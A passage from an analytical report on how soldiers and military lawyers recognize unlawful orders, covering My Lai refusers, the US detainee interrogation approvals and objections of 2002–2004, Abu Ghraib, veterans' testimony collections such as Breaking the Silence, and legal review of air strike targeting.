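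Seeing others refuse seems to help soldiers disobey, since disobedience spread in some of Whitehead's cases. According to Asia Times, she also found that even indirect disobedience can have this effect, but that refusers are most effective when they act openly. At the ditch, however, Dursi's open refusal did not stop Meadlo, who was already firing and tried to make Dursi join in. Refusal may influence others more before anyone has killed, since Staub points out how hard it is to stop afterwards.

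A practical way out also helps, as the quiet evasions at Józefów showed. Grzesik left the ditch because Calley sent him to help search the village, and Carter's wound got him out, whatever his reason for it. Whitehead distinguishes direct from indirect disobedience. Indirect disobedience is safer for the soldier, but it may do nothing for the victims, as with accepting Trapp's offer. She concludes that much depends on whether military institutions will let soldiers disobey illegal orders. Thompson had a radio, a helicopter and a chain of command separate from Calley's, so he could do more than most soldiers, however brave.

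All this evidence comes from refusers who became known, and they may be unusual. The public knows about Dursi and Maples mainly because prosecutors tried their lieutenant and other soldiers testified about the ditch. A man who wandered off at the edge of the village, or fired over people's heads, had no reason to mention it. Leebaw (2017), in *Justice and the faithless*, notes that examples of disobedience play a part in the legal reasoning behind war crimes prosecutions. Lawyers therefore have more reason to look for clear, admirable refusals than for confused or self-interested ones.

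Studies of refusers also need to compare them with the men who fired. Finding that eight in ten refusers had a strict religious upbringing would mean little if eight in ten shooters had one too. Even a careful comparison within one unit would miss the most successful refusals, in which a sergeant or lieutenant talked his commander out of the order, because no massacre followed and nobody investigated.

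## Detainee abuse after 2001: when lawyers had approved it

At My Lai, the soldiers had at most a captain's spoken order to kill the villagers. After 2001, American interrogators who stripped prisoners, forced them into painful positions or frightened them with dogs often had written approval that government lawyers had endorsed. Armies tell soldiers who doubt an order to ask a lawyer, so these approvals weakened one of the main ways of correcting a mistake about whether an order is lawful.

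The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) is the fullest official account of the military's policy. Investigators reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents for it. It begins with President George W. Bush's decision in February 2002 that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al Qaeda members, and that Taliban prisoners were not prisoners of war. He told the armed forces to treat both groups humanely as a matter of policy, "to the extent appropriate and consistent with military necessity". Apparently nobody defined "humanely" or "military necessity". A former legal adviser at one US command told the committee that the order was hard to apply because it replaced a well-established rule with a policy open to interpretation.

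Many of the harsh techniques came from a course that prepares American troops for capture by an enemy who ignores the Geneva Conventions. Instructors slap students, hood them, strip them and keep them awake. These methods are partly based on ones Chinese interrogators used to extract false confessions during the Korean War. One instructor said the course was based on "illegal exploitation" of prisoners. The armed forces had therefore taught some of their own members that captors who ignore the law treat prisoners this way.

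### The approvals

On 1 August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, issued two opinions on interrogation. John Yoo, a deputy in the office, drafted them and his superior, Jay Bybee, signed them. The first defined torture narrowly, so that physical pain counted only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The second approved specific techniques for the CIA, including waterboarding, in which an interrogator pours water over a prisoner's covered face to make him feel he is drowning.

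The military's approval began at Guantánamo Bay, the US base in Cuba that held suspected terrorists. On 2 October, a CIA lawyer told the staff there that what counted as torture was "basically subject to perception", according to the minutes. "If the detainee dies you're doing it wrong," he added. Nine days later the commander asked for permission to use 18 techniques in three categories:

| Category | Examples | Defense Secretary's decision, 2 December 2002 |
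|---|---|---|
| I | Yelling, deception | Approved |
| II | Stress positions, isolation, hooding, removal of clothing, use of phobias such as fear of dogs | Approved |
| III | Threatening the detainee or his family with death, exposure to cold, simulated suffocation, light pushing | Only light pushing and similar contact approved |

Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, the senior legal adviser at Guantánamo, reviewed the list with her staff over a holiday weekend. She argued that the Geneva Conventions did not protect the detainees, and that interrogators could use force in good faith for a legitimate government purpose. In her view, the techniques would break the law against torture only if interrogators specifically intended to cause severe physical pain or prolonged mental harm. She assumed they would inflict no severe pain. She also cited a lack of evidence of lasting mental harm, but did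 no research. Behavioral scientists at the base had just warned in writing that harm might emerge months or years later.

But Beaver did recognize that some of the methods would violate the military's own law against assault. She still recommended approval, and suggested giving interrogators permission or immunity in advance. The Marine Corps replied that it knew of no authority for permitting a crime beforehand.

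On 27 November William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, sent Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld a one-page memo recommending approval of 15 of the 18 techniques. Haynes later cited only one written legal opinion in support, Beaver's. She had expected more senior lawyers to check it, and said she was "shocked" that the department relied on it. Rumsfeld signed the memo on 2 December. Beside his signature he noted that he stood for 8 to 10 hours a day, and asked why interrogators could make a detainee stand for only four.

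### The lawyers who objected

All four services had raised legal concerns in early November, before Haynes made his recommendation. Air Force lawyers wrote that some techniques could count as torture. The Army's lawyers thought that stress positions and the use of detainees' phobias would probably be criminal maltreatment, and that death threats and simulated suffocation clearly violated the law against torture. The Navy supported developing new techniques but wanted a more detailed review first. Major Sam McCahon, who advised the task force investigating detainees for possible trial, warned that its agents might be liable merely for knowing about abuse and failing to intervene or report it.

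Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began a full review of the request. She testified that the chairman told her to stop because Haynes was worried about how many people would see the request and the services' comments on it. Neither man recalled this, but they did not dispute her account.

Alberto Mora, the Navy's civilian general counsel, learned of the request only after Rumsfeld had approved it. His *Statement for the Record* (Mora, 2004) describes how the head of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) came to him on 17 December with reports of abuse at Guantánamo. NCIS agents there considered the treatment unlawful. They had heard a rumor that someone senior in Washington had authorized it but had not seen the authorization. The service's chief psychologist warned Mora of "force drift", the tendency of interrogators who find some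 force useful to keep using more.

Mora met Haynes on 20 December and argued that the approval had no clear limits. He asked how long an interrogator could keep a man in total darkness, and whether he could put a detainee in a coffin or exploit a phobia until the man went mad. He added that several techniques might amount to torture in combination even if none did alone. Mora left confident that Rumsfeld had signed the approval by oversight and that Haynes would correct the mistake. When he learned in January that nothing had changed, he began to suspect that the policy was deliberate.

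At their next meeting Haynes said that some officials thought the techniques were necessary to stop further attacks. Mora admitted that he would probably torture a terrorist himself to prevent an imminent nuclear attack, and accept the personal consequences. But he did not think this justified changing the law, or that Guantánamo presented that situation. He also cited a European case in which the court held that similar British methods in Northern Ireland were inhuman and degrading, though not torture. JURIST's *Memo shows Pentagon questioned legality of Gitmo interrogations in 2003* (2005) adds that, according to notes of Pentagon meetings in 2003, he warned senior officials that they could face prosecution.

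On 15 January 2003 Mora gave Haynes an unsigned memo setting out his objections, and said he would sign it that afternoon unless the techniques were being suspended. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval the same day. By his own account, Mora threatened only to sign a memo addressed to Haynes and Dalton, though National Security Archive's *Alberto Mora* describes this as a threat to expose the policy. Signing the memo would still have put on record that the Navy's top lawyer considered the techniques unlawful. His deadline probably hastened the decision, though Haynes had told him five days earlier that changes might be coming.

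Rumsfeld then had Haynes set up a working group to study interrogation. Yoo supplied another opinion, and the group's leaders treated it as binding and rejected contributions that conflicted with it. In the final version of the opinion, dated 14 March, Yoo argued that the criminal laws against torture and assault did not apply to properly authorized military interrogations of enemy fighters in wartime. When Mora asked him whether the President could order torture, Yoo said yes.

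The services' senior judge advocates objected in a series of memos, which the American Civil Liberties Union dates to February and March 2003. Major General Jack Rives of the Air Force wrote that the more extreme techniques were crimes on their face and put interrogators at risk of prosecution. The Pentagon working group still recommended sleep deprivation, slapping and removal of clothing. In April Rumsfeld approved 24 techniques, fewer than the working group had proposed, and invited requests for more. In August he approved a special plan for one detainee that apparently included hooding and sensory deprivation.

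Mora did not know about most of this. He never received the group's final report, and until May 2004 he assumed the group had never finished it. He also believed the abuse at Guantánamo had stopped in January 2003.

### Why trained lawyers disagreed

Beaver and McCahon were both military lawyers working on Guantánamo in the same autumn, and they assessed much the same list of techniques. A lack of legal training can't explain why only Beaver recommended approval.

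The lawyers had different roles. Beaver advised the general who wanted the techniques, while McCahon's task force needed evidence that a court would accept, and coerced statements could ruin its cases. The service lawyers worked for organizations whose members might be prosecuted. But these roles don't fully explain the lawyers' views. Mary Walker, who led the working group, was general counsel of the Air Force, the same job that Mora held in the Navy. When he warned her that Yoo's draft was "fundamentally in error", she replied that she disagreed. Rives, who was also in the Air Force, sided with Mora.

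Physical distance from the interrogations explains even less. Beaver was at Guantánamo, as were the agents who complained to NCIS, while Yoo and Mora both worked in or near Washington. Independence from the people who wanted results seems to have mattered more. Mora had no responsibility for interrogation, and nobody had asked him to find a way to permit it. This made it easier for him to object, but also for others to exclude him after he objected.

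The question each lawyer started with probably mattered too. Yoo asked where criminal liability for torture began, and told Mora that his job was to state the law, not to decide policy. Beaver asked whether each technique on a list could be lawful under favorable assumptions. Mora first heard what interrogators were doing to particular men, then asked what in the approval would stop it from getting worse. If a lawyer assumes that nobody will suffer severe pain, the analysis leaves out much of what makes the act a crime.

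The objectors were not completely consistent. Dalton called Beaver's analysis "woefully inadequate", but said she was satisfied with the techniques that Haynes recommended to Rumsfeld. Mora recalls agreeing in February that a color-coded chart of techniques conformed to the law. The working group's draft from that month contains such a chart. The draft recommended waterboarding even though the chart marked it red, which meant that it had a major legal or policy problem that could not be eliminated. Mora may have seen a different version, or meant only that the chart's colors were correct.

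### From Guantánamo to Abu Ghraib

Rumsfeld's December approval applied only to Guantánamo and lasted six weeks, but a copy reached Afghanistan. Captain Carolyn Wood, an intelligence officer there, saw a slide presentation of the techniques in January 2003. Nine days after Rumsfeld withdrew his approval, a military lawyer in Afghanistan wrote a memo recommending the removal of clothing and discussing how to exploit "the Arab fear of dogs".

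A special operations unit took an interrogation policy from Afghanistan to Iraq, where Wood later ran interrogations at Abu Ghraib prison. She obtained the unit's policy and proposed it to her superiors almost unchanged. On 14 September 2003 Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the commander in Iraq, authorized stress positions, sleep management and the use of dogs, although he knew that lawyers were still debating whether some of these were legal. After lawyers at his higher headquarters objected, he issued a narrower policy on 12 October, but it left interrogators unsure about the rules on using dogs. The legal argument used for Guantánamo did not cover Iraq, because the Geneva Conventions applied fully there.

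The abuse at Abu Ghraib falls into three groups:

| Treatment | Status in Iraq in late 2003 |
|---|---|
| Dogs, stress positions, sleep management | Approved in September; restricted or unclear from October |
| Forced nudity | Not in Sanchez's policy, but approved for Guantánamo the year before |
| Beatings and sexual humiliation by guards | No known approval |

Major General George Fay, who investigated Abu Ghraib for the Army, traced the use of forced nudity there back through Afghanistan to Guantánamo. He concluded that it contributed to a climate that seemed to condone "depravity and degradation". The documents are good evidence for the first two groups but weaker evidence for the third, since no document shows anyone authorizing guards to pile naked prisoners into a pyramid. A panel under former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger concluded in 2004 that the photographed abuse was not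 part of authorized interrogations and that its victims were not intelligence targets.

The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the claim that a few soldiers had acted on their own. In *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, its chairman, Levin (2009), accused senior officials of trying to shift the blame to low-ranking soldiers. Both the officials and the soldiers can be responsible. Guards who hit prisoners committed crimes that no policy authorized, but in a prison where official policy had already made nakedness and fear look normal.

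In September 2003 Colonel Steven Kleinman, an Air Force reservist, went to Iraq with a team of instructors from a resistance course. Their superiors had allowed them to use the course's techniques on detainees. Kleinman testified that he intervened to stop abusive interrogations. In one, an interrogator was repeatedly slapping a kneeling man. In another, two of Kleinman's teammates stripped a hooded prisoner and left him shackled to stand for 12 hours. The two presumably knew as well as he did that the course simulated illegal treatment.

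### Fishback's question and Darby's photographs

Captain Ian Fishback, a West Point graduate who served in Afghanistan and Iraq with the 82nd Airborne Division, spent 17 months, by his own count, trying to find out which rules governed detainees. In a September 2005 letter to Senator John McCain, he wrote that his leaders' words and actions had led him to believe that US policy did not require applying the Geneva Conventions in either country. He was wrong about Iraq, and he began asking questions when Rumsfeld testified on 7 May 2004 that American forces followed the Conventions there. He asked his commanders, several military lawyers, an inspector general, members of Congress and a West Point instructor in the law of war, and got no clear and consistent answer.

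Fishback blamed the confusion for abuses ranging from sleep deprivation to broken bones and murder. He knew that murder was a crime, but he could not get a standard for treatment that his superiors might have approved, such as keeping a prisoner awake or exhausting him with exercise. Answering "I don't know" on a knowledge test would lower his score, even though it would reflect what the Army had told its officers more accurately than a confident answer.

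In January 2004, Specialist Joseph Darby, a military policeman at Abu Ghraib, gave Army investigators discs of photographs that he had received from another guard, Charles Graner. The photographs showed guards posing with naked and humiliated prisoners. Darby later testified that what he saw went against his own beliefs and what he had learned about the rules of war. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that a soldier recognized abuse as unlawful, although he had not been ordered to take part in it.

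Others in Darby's unit had seen the abuse and kept quiet, and some had smiled for the camera. They may have thought it was permitted, or known it was a crime and expected no consequences, so his case doesn't show that everyone recognized it as abuse. Darby had tried to stay anonymous, but Rumsfeld named him in the same testimony that prompted Fishback's search. Threats later kept Darby from returning to his hometown. A court-martial rejected Graner's claim that he had followed orders and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

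### Relying on official advice

Jack Goldsmith, who took over the OLC in 2003, considered both Yoo's memo and the first August 2002 opinion legally flawed. He told Haynes in December 2003 to stop relying on the memo, and withdrew the opinion in June 2004. By then, people had acted on the advice for more than a year, and Congress had to decide how to treat them.

Congress partly answered Fishback with the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005. The act limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual and banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody. It also created a defense for personnel prosecuted over officially authorized interrogations of suspected foreign terrorists. The test is the same as for soldiers who plead obedience to orders, except that courts should treat good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice as an important factor in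 deciding whether a person of ordinary sense would have known the interrogation was unlawful. In 2006 Congress extended the defense back to September 2001. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said that the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith within its earlier advice.

The case for this defense is strong. An interrogator has no authority to overrule the OLC and usually knows less law than its lawyers. It is unfair for a government to tell him an act is lawful and then imprison him for it. If staff could never rely on such opinions, including the Justice Department's 2025 opinion on boat strikes, legal advice would be of little use to them, and some would refuse lawful orders out of fear.

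Critics reply that some acts are plainly criminal even if a lawyer has approved them. No legal opinion would excuse a soldier for shooting a bound prisoner, and many people would say the same of repeatedly bringing a prisoner to the point of suffocation. Otherwise a government could legalize any crime by finding one willing lawyer, and Mora's dispute with Yoo suggests that such a lawyer is easy to find.

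The strength of the reliance argument depends on who is making it. A junior interrogator who heard only that the Defense Secretary had approved stress positions has a reasonable claim. Haynes's claim is weak because he had access to the services' objections and requested the opinion that the working group then had to follow. Anyone who read Beaver's review had also seen her warning that some methods broke military law and that those who used them would need immunity, which is very different from being told that the methods were lawful. Approval also applies only under the conditions the lawyers assumed. In a letter to the CIA's general counsel, the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) emphasized that its approval of nine techniques rested on certain assumptions, so an interrogator who departed from those could not safely rely on it.

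The manifest-unlawfulness test relies on a soldier noticing that an order is out of the ordinary, and legal approval can make the order seem routine. Forced standing looks like a regulated procedure when it has a four-hour limit, a place on an official list and the Defense Secretary's signature. A soldier who still feels uneasy can assume that more qualified people have dealt with the problem. The effect is probably strongest for treatment that is cruel but leaves no wounds. The NCIS agents resisted this effect, perhaps because they had their own professional rules for interrogation and a superior outside the chain of command that ran the questioning.

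Nobody knows how many interrogators would have recognized these orders as unlawful if no lawyer had approved them. The 2006 survey answers on torture that Human Rights First publicized don't show this, because the survey had no comparison group that had received different signals from officials. Researchers could find out by adapting the Australian bomb-maker experiment to forced standing or sleep deprivation. They would give some soldiers a legal opinion in favor of the order, some an opinion against it and some none, then ask each soldier whether the order is lawful.

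## Soldiers' testimony about rules of engagement they thought unlawful

Captain Fishback spent 17 months asking his superiors which rules applied to detainees. Other soldiers raise their doubts only after leaving the army, often with veterans' groups that interview them about what they saw and did, check their accounts and publish them as collections. Many of the accounts concern rules of engagement, a military's own directives on when its members may use force. Some also show when the soldier began to think an order was wrong.

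### How veterans collect testimony

Israeli veterans who had served in the West Bank city of Hebron founded Breaking the Silence in 2004. The group campaigns to end Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, and says it has collected testimony from more than 1,400 soldiers. In *Stories from an occupation* (2014), co-founder Yehuda Shaul explains how the group finds soldiers to interview. A researcher meets a soldier for coffee, interviews him if he is willing, and asks him to recommend friends. If a researcher gets ten phone numbers, three people might agree to talk. Researchers also approach soldiers at the conferences that prepare them for civilian life.

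Interviewers meet each witness in person and establish who he is. They then compare his account with other sources, such as soldiers who were nearby, Palestinian residents and journalists, and send the text to Israel's military censor. The Independent reports that the group rejected some accounts of the 2014 Gaza war because it found no supporting evidence. Most witnesses withhold their names from the public because they fear pressure from the army and Israeli society.

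These checks can confirm where a soldier served and what happened there, but not what he thought when he heard an order. Breaking the Silence accepts that nobody can verify a witness's impressions and feelings, so what a soldier says about recognizing an order as unlawful at the time is the least reliable part of any account.

### The Winter Soldier hearings

Vietnam Veterans Against the War held the first Winter Soldier hearings in Detroit from 31 January to 2 February 1971. More than 100 veterans described acts they had seen or committed. The rosters in the group's *Winter Soldier Investigation* (1971) give the veterans' names, ages, ranks and units. The organizers wanted to show that massacres like My Lai resulted from policy rather than from a few bad soldiers.

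Scott Camil, a former Marine sergeant, testified that his unit counted any Vietnamese person it killed as Viet Cong. He said the Marines had learned to believe that whatever they did was for the good of the country and therefore all right. If he remembered correctly, he had no doubts to suppress while he was in Vietnam. He later came to see the killings as crimes.

Iraq Veterans Against the War held similar hearings near Washington in March 2008. Hart Viges, who had served in the 82nd Airborne Division, described a radio order to fire on all taxis in an Iraqi town because the enemy was using them. A sniper asked whether he had heard correctly. The officer repeated the order, and the units opened fire. The sniper seems to have seen the problem within seconds, but repeating the order was enough to end the discussion. This evidence is indirect, because Viges was recalling another man's question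 after about five years.

Jason Washburn, a former Marine corporal, testified that his unit carried spare weapons or shovels to leave beside civilians it shot by mistake, to make them look like insurgents. Marines who carried these items for that purpose must have known that such a shooting could get them into trouble, but the practice doesn't show that they thought their rules of engagement were unlawful.

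Critics attacked the 1971 hearings as propaganda. American Thinker's *Winter Soldier Tales (1)* (2004) puts "testimony" in quotation marks and stresses that actress Jane Fonda and lawyer Mark Lane provided most of the money. Historians Against the War replies that the organizers worked hard to verify that the witnesses were genuine. Senator Mark Hatfield entered the testimony in the Congressional Record in April 1971 and called for an investigation. Historian Guenter Lewy later wrote that naval investigators had found veterans who swore they had never been in Detroit, although someone had testified there under their names. In 2004 the Navy could not confirm that a report of these findings existed, so Lewy's account is weak evidence against the hearings. In 2008 a Pentagon spokesman said such incidents did not represent American conduct, which could be true even if every witness was honest.

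### Soldiers who doubted an order and obeyed it

Breaking the Silence's *This is How We Fought in Gaza* contains 111 testimonies from more than 60 soldiers who took part in the 2014 war, about a quarter of them officers. Many said their commanders had told them that the residents had fled after Israeli warnings, so anyone still there was an enemy. But civilians who stay after a warning keep their legal protection, and a soldier may not shoot someone merely for being there.

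In NPR's *Israeli Soldiers* (2015), a tank gunner describes standing up and asking, "Is it real?" when his commander said that anything within 200 yards was fair game. The commander said yes. The gunner's earlier service in the West Bank and on the Lebanese border had taught him different standards, which probably helped him notice the change. He still went on to fire a shell at a target of his own choosing in memory of a dead soldier, and joined in a game of trying to hit moving cars.

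The New York Review of Books quotes another Israeli soldier, whose unit went out to avenge six dead comrades. He asked who the intended victims were and what they had done. He learned that the killer was only suspected of having passed through their checkpoint, and that "it doesn't matter". He then shot one of them dead, though by his account they never fired back. He had asked the questions a lawyer would have asked, and the answers should have made it plain to him that the order was illegal.

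Neither man called the order illegal in these passages. The gunner called it "weird" and "vague". In the 2014 collection, an engineer describes a "bizarre order" to fire at a mosque every hour. His commanders believed the mosque contained a tunnel and perhaps fighters, in which case firing at it may have been lawful. His surprise, like the gunner's, therefore does not show that he recognized an order as unlawful.

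A first sergeant said his platoon had orders to treat anyone not visibly surrendering as a threat, and to shoot suspicious animals. The soldiers argued about shooting the animals and in practice didn't do it. He mentioned no argument about the rule on people, but he also said he never saw a Palestinian there, so he may never have had to apply it.

### Rules that made sense at the time

Another infantryman in the 2014 collection said his unit had orders to shoot anyone it spotted, whether or not the person posed a threat, "and that makes sense to me." He had asked for fire on a spot where he thought he saw movement, which he conceded might have been a curtain. He still defended the rule when he testified. His account is valuable because it records a failure to recognize an unlawful order, which people who come forward to denounce an order can rarely report about themselves.

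Breaking the Silence's *The Perimeter* (2025) describes a strip 800 to 1,500 meters wide that the army cleared inside Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The basic order was to keep Palestinians out by shooting at them, sometimes to drive them away but mostly to kill. Nothing on the ground marked the edge of the strip. The report rests on testimony from just over ten soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some of them were troubled that the army treated everyone who entered certain areas as a terrorist.

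A sergeant first class who served in the strip in August 2024 told Breaking the Silence that the orders were to kill adult men and to drive women and children away with warning fire. Reservists in his unit kept asking whether the Palestinians knew about the line, and nobody really had an answer. The sergeant assumed that anyone who entered a known "dead zone" either wanted to die or was prepared to risk his life. His reasoning fails because, as he had just explained, the line was unmarked, and a farmer who doesn't know where it is reveals nothing about his intentions by crossing it. The reservists had noticed this problem, but the sergeant doesn't say that any of them refused to fire.

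Repetition can also make such a rule seem normal. TRT World's *Israeli soldiers killed civilians, aid seekers in Gaza* quotes a tank commander named Daniel, who spoke in a British television documentary about claims that every Palestinian was a legitimate target: "You hear that all the time, so you start to believe it." In the same documentary, Captain Yotam Vilk said that soldiers in Gaza did not apply the army's usual test, which allows fire only at someone with the means, intent and ability to cause harm. He said they fired on suspicion, for instance at a person walking in a forbidden place. Vilk could say how the practice departed from the army's standard, but his remarks don't establish when he first recognized this.

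### Recognition at home

IBTimes UK's *IDF Soldier Exposes Gaza 'Dog Line' Where Palestinians Were Shot on Sight* relays an interview that an infantryman using the name Jonathan gave to The Economist's magazine. He now calls what his unit did illegal and immoral. He said that most of the people it killed were unarmed, and that it sometimes killed many people without checking for weapons or uniforms. The unit also forced a Palestinian man to search buildings for booby traps before the soldiers entered. Jonathan's platoon argued about how much to feed him and whether to beat him, but not about whether they could use him as a human shield.

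The law of armed conflict plainly forbids this, so the platoon missed the most serious violation even though it was willing to argue about the man's treatment. Al Jazeera's *أشعر بالعار.. جندي إسرائيلي يكشف فظائع جيش الاحتلال في غزة* also reports that Jonathan's family asked him, while he was home on leave, why soldiers were burning houses in Gaza. He had never thought about it and had no convincing answer. The question came from people outside his unit, when he was away from the combat that seems to erode soldiers' judgment.

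In *How I became involved with Breaking the Silence*, Stollar describes a longer delay. In 2008 a former classmate asked him to testify about his military service. Stollar said he had nothing to tell, and realized how wrong he was only when the classmate insisted. He later led Breaking the Silence's research team.

The classmate may have led Stollar to examine events he had considered routine, or may have given him a political view of the occupation that made ordinary duties look like abuses. Breaking the Silence says that most of its testimonies don't concern clear violations of military law, so a witness who regrets his service may have recognized something he considers immoral without having received an unlawful order. Jonathan's case is stronger evidence that a soldier can recognize illegality later, because using a human shield is illegal whatever one thinks of the war.

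### The orders to fire near aid sites

Soldiers spoke much sooner about the food distribution sites that opened in Gaza in 2025. *‘It’s a Killing Field’* (Hasson, Kubovich and Peleg, 2025), a report for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, covers the month before its publication. Officers and soldiers told the reporters that commanders had ordered troops to shoot at unarmed crowds to drive them away, even when the crowds clearly posed no threat.

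GDN Online's *Soldiers ‘ordered to shoot unarmed Palestinians waiting at aid centre’* quotes a soldier who said that between one and five people died each day where he was posted. He said the army treated the crowd as a hostile force, using machine guns, grenade launchers and mortars but no tear gas or other crowd control. The shooting stopped when the center opened, which was how people knew they could approach. His complaint about tear gas suggests that he knew how soldiers could have handled a crowd lawfully, and so had recognized the problem within weeks at most. He describes the firing as routine and does not say that he refused to take part.

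Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defense Minister Israel Katz called the report "malicious falsehoods" and a "blood libel", according to Michigan Public (2025). The military prosecution nevertheless called for a review of possible war crimes. This means the army's own lawyers thought the allegations deserved an investigation, though it is not a finding that the soldiers told the truth.

### Denials, anonymity and missing context

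The army's main answer is that its orders forbid what the witnesses describe. A spokesman told The Economist that soldiers receive detailed, binding rules of engagement and must presume a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. When three reservists told the Associated Press that they had orders to shoot anyone who crossed the "yellow line", the edge of the area Israel held after the October 2025 ceasefire, the army replied that its rules require warnings first, according to Anadolu Agency's *Killing Palestinians is ‘pleasure’*. The army's statements and the soldiers' accounts could both be true. Breaking the Silence wrote that in the 2014 war official orders allowed fire only at an identified threat, but commanders gave soldiers looser rules in person. Investigators would have to establish what each commander said at his briefing to settle the matter.

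HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, objects that outsiders cannot verify anonymous testimony. The same problem affects anonymous American accounts from 2026. The Guardian interviewed four of the buffer-zone witnesses, who confirmed the accounts. This shows that these four exist and stand by what they said, but it is not independent evidence, because their testimony was already in the collection. Press reports may also overlap with the collection, since Breaking the Silence put some soldiers in touch with journalists. Captain Vilk's account is easier to check because he gave his name.

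Breaking the Silence says that nobody has proved any of its testimonies false, and that it caught several impostors, including a member of parliament who invented combat service. But a 2016 television investigation found exaggerations, honest mistakes and unfounded rumors alongside many verified stories, according to Let's Play Index's *Breaking the Silence (organization)*. The group replied that later inquiries had uncovered details its witnesses could not have known. This fairly defends the witnesses' honesty, but it doesn't establish that every account is accurate.

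Bernhardt (2015), in *Israeli Soldiers Angered by ‘Breaking the Silence’ Claims Against IDF*, reports that other veterans responded to the 2014 collection with their own accounts. Under the hashtag "my truth", they described how they had avoided harming Palestinians and how some civilians had taken part in attacks. These accounts add context but don't contradict the first set, because units fought under different commanders. One witness in the 2014 collection gave similar context, saying that soldiers had found an old man rigged with explosives, and that his unit then had orders to shoot near the feet of anyone who approached and to kill those who kept coming.

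Critics also ask why witnesses didn't report crimes when they saw them, as a former infantryman does in The Jerusalem Post's *An open letter to Breaking the Silence*. Breaking the Silence answers that soldiers need time to come to terms with what they did. That may be true, but the delay makes it hard to tell when a soldier recognized an order as unlawful. One who testifies five years later may have recognized it at the time and been afraid to say so.

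The group has also made official investigation harder by not helping military police investigate the soldiers it interviews. It believes that the army would punish low-ranking men and spare those who set the policy. Prosecutors tried to force it to name witnesses from the 2014 war but withdrew the demand in 2017. According to the group, military police investigators told the television program that they had closed dozens of cases based on its testimonies only because the truth could harm the state. The army later announced an investigation into the use of human shields in Gaza, but had charged no soldiers by the time of Jonathan's interview. Without trials or published findings, few of these accounts have faced cross-examination.

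### The soldiers who do not testify

The collections are good evidence that some soldiers doubted an order at once but obeyed it, and that others recognized the problem only after returning home. They also record the reasoning that kept soldiers from recognizing it, such as the sergeant's assumption about people who crossed an invisible line. They can't show how common any of this is.

Breaking the Silence's witnesses chose to speak, and often came through friends who had already testified. The seven in ten people who won't talk could include men who saw nothing wrong as well as men who know they committed a crime. Soldiers who felt untroubled had little reason to call a researcher, and a lieutenant quoted in *In their own words*, a set of extracts from the 2014 testimonies, said many of his fellow reservists felt little pity and "sleep just fine at night".

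A researcher could better estimate what share of soldiers think an order is unlawful by interviewing every member of one platoon that received a legally doubtful order, including those with no complaint. Each soldier would describe the order as he understood it before the researcher mentioned the law. Some would refuse to take part, but the researcher would at least know how many.

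## How reliable legal advisers are in targeting decisions

The reservists in Gaza who asked whether Palestinians knew about the unmarked line had nobody who could answer them. But before a planned air strike, many armed forces have a lawyer examine the target. This legal adviser should be the person in the chain of command most likely to recognize an unlawful order, because they know the law, usually work away from the fighting and may have days to think.

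### The duty to have advisers

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to have lawyers available to advise commanders "when necessary". The lawyers must advise on how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol, and on how to teach this law to the troops (quoted in full in Dinstein 2021, *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*).

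The Geneva Conventions of 1949 do not require states to provide legal advisers to military commanders, but Additional Protocol I of 1977 does. Draper (2010), in *Role of legal advisers in armed forces*, credits Canadian experts with introducing the rule during preparatory talks in the early 1970s. According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, many states had begun employing lawyers to advise commanders as the law became more complex. The United States has not joined the Protocol and objects to many of its provisions, but it accepts this one. The ICRC also bases the duty on customary law, which binds states that have not joined.

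Article 82 does not require a commander to consult a lawyer before each strike or to follow the advice he gets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) calls legal advice essential but describes the advisers' role as one of support. A lawyer who thinks a strike is unlawful can object, and in some forces can take the matter to a more senior lawyer, but the commander still decides and is responsible for the order.

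### One strike from nomination to approval

Suppose that an air force wants to bomb a warehouse where it believes the enemy stores rockets. The example is invented and the details vary between forces, but the steps roughly follow American practice:

1. *Nomination.* A planning team proposes the warehouse as a target. Analysts put together a file with satellite images, intercepted calls and a description of what the building is for.
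2. *Checking the intelligence.* Other analysts examine whether the file supports the claim about rockets.
3. *Legal review of the target.* The lawyer asks whether the warehouse is a military objective. It must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. The lawyer also checks the rules of engagement and any list of protected sites nearby.
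4. *Estimating the harm.* Specialists choose a weapon and estimate that a daytime strike would kill eight civilians. The lawyer asks about feasible precautions, and the planners find that a smaller bomb at 3 a.m. would reduce the estimate to two.
5. *Approval.* The commander hears from his intelligence, operations and legal staff. The lawyer advises that the night strike is lawful, and the commander approves it. If the estimate exceeded what the rules of engagement let him approve, he would have to refer the strike to a superior.

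The lawyer knows the warehouse mainly through the file. If a guard's family sleeps in a back room and none of the analysts noticed, the estimate of two deaths is wrong, even though the lawyer applied the law correctly to the facts in the file. Of the five steps at the start of this report, the lawyer is mainly responsible for recognizing illegality and relies on other people to see the facts.

A careful adviser can reduce this dependence by asking how long the analysts watched the building and whether they watched it at night. Advisers have much less time for such questions when a target appears suddenly and may be gone in ten minutes. They also mostly work in headquarters, so a private who receives a doubtful order on patrol usually can't consult one.

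### Influence and independence

In *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, Dickinson (2009) used interviews and research on organizations to study how lawyers embedded with American troops influence decisions. She concluded that these lawyers are most likely to encourage compliance with the law when they work closely with the troops, are committed to the rules, answer to an independent hierarchy, and can reward compliance or penalize violations.

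Lawyers can gain influence by being embedded with a unit. A commander is more likely to call a lawyer who has lived with his unit for months and understands its weapons than to call a stranger at a distant headquarters. He may also call earlier, while the planners can still change the plan.

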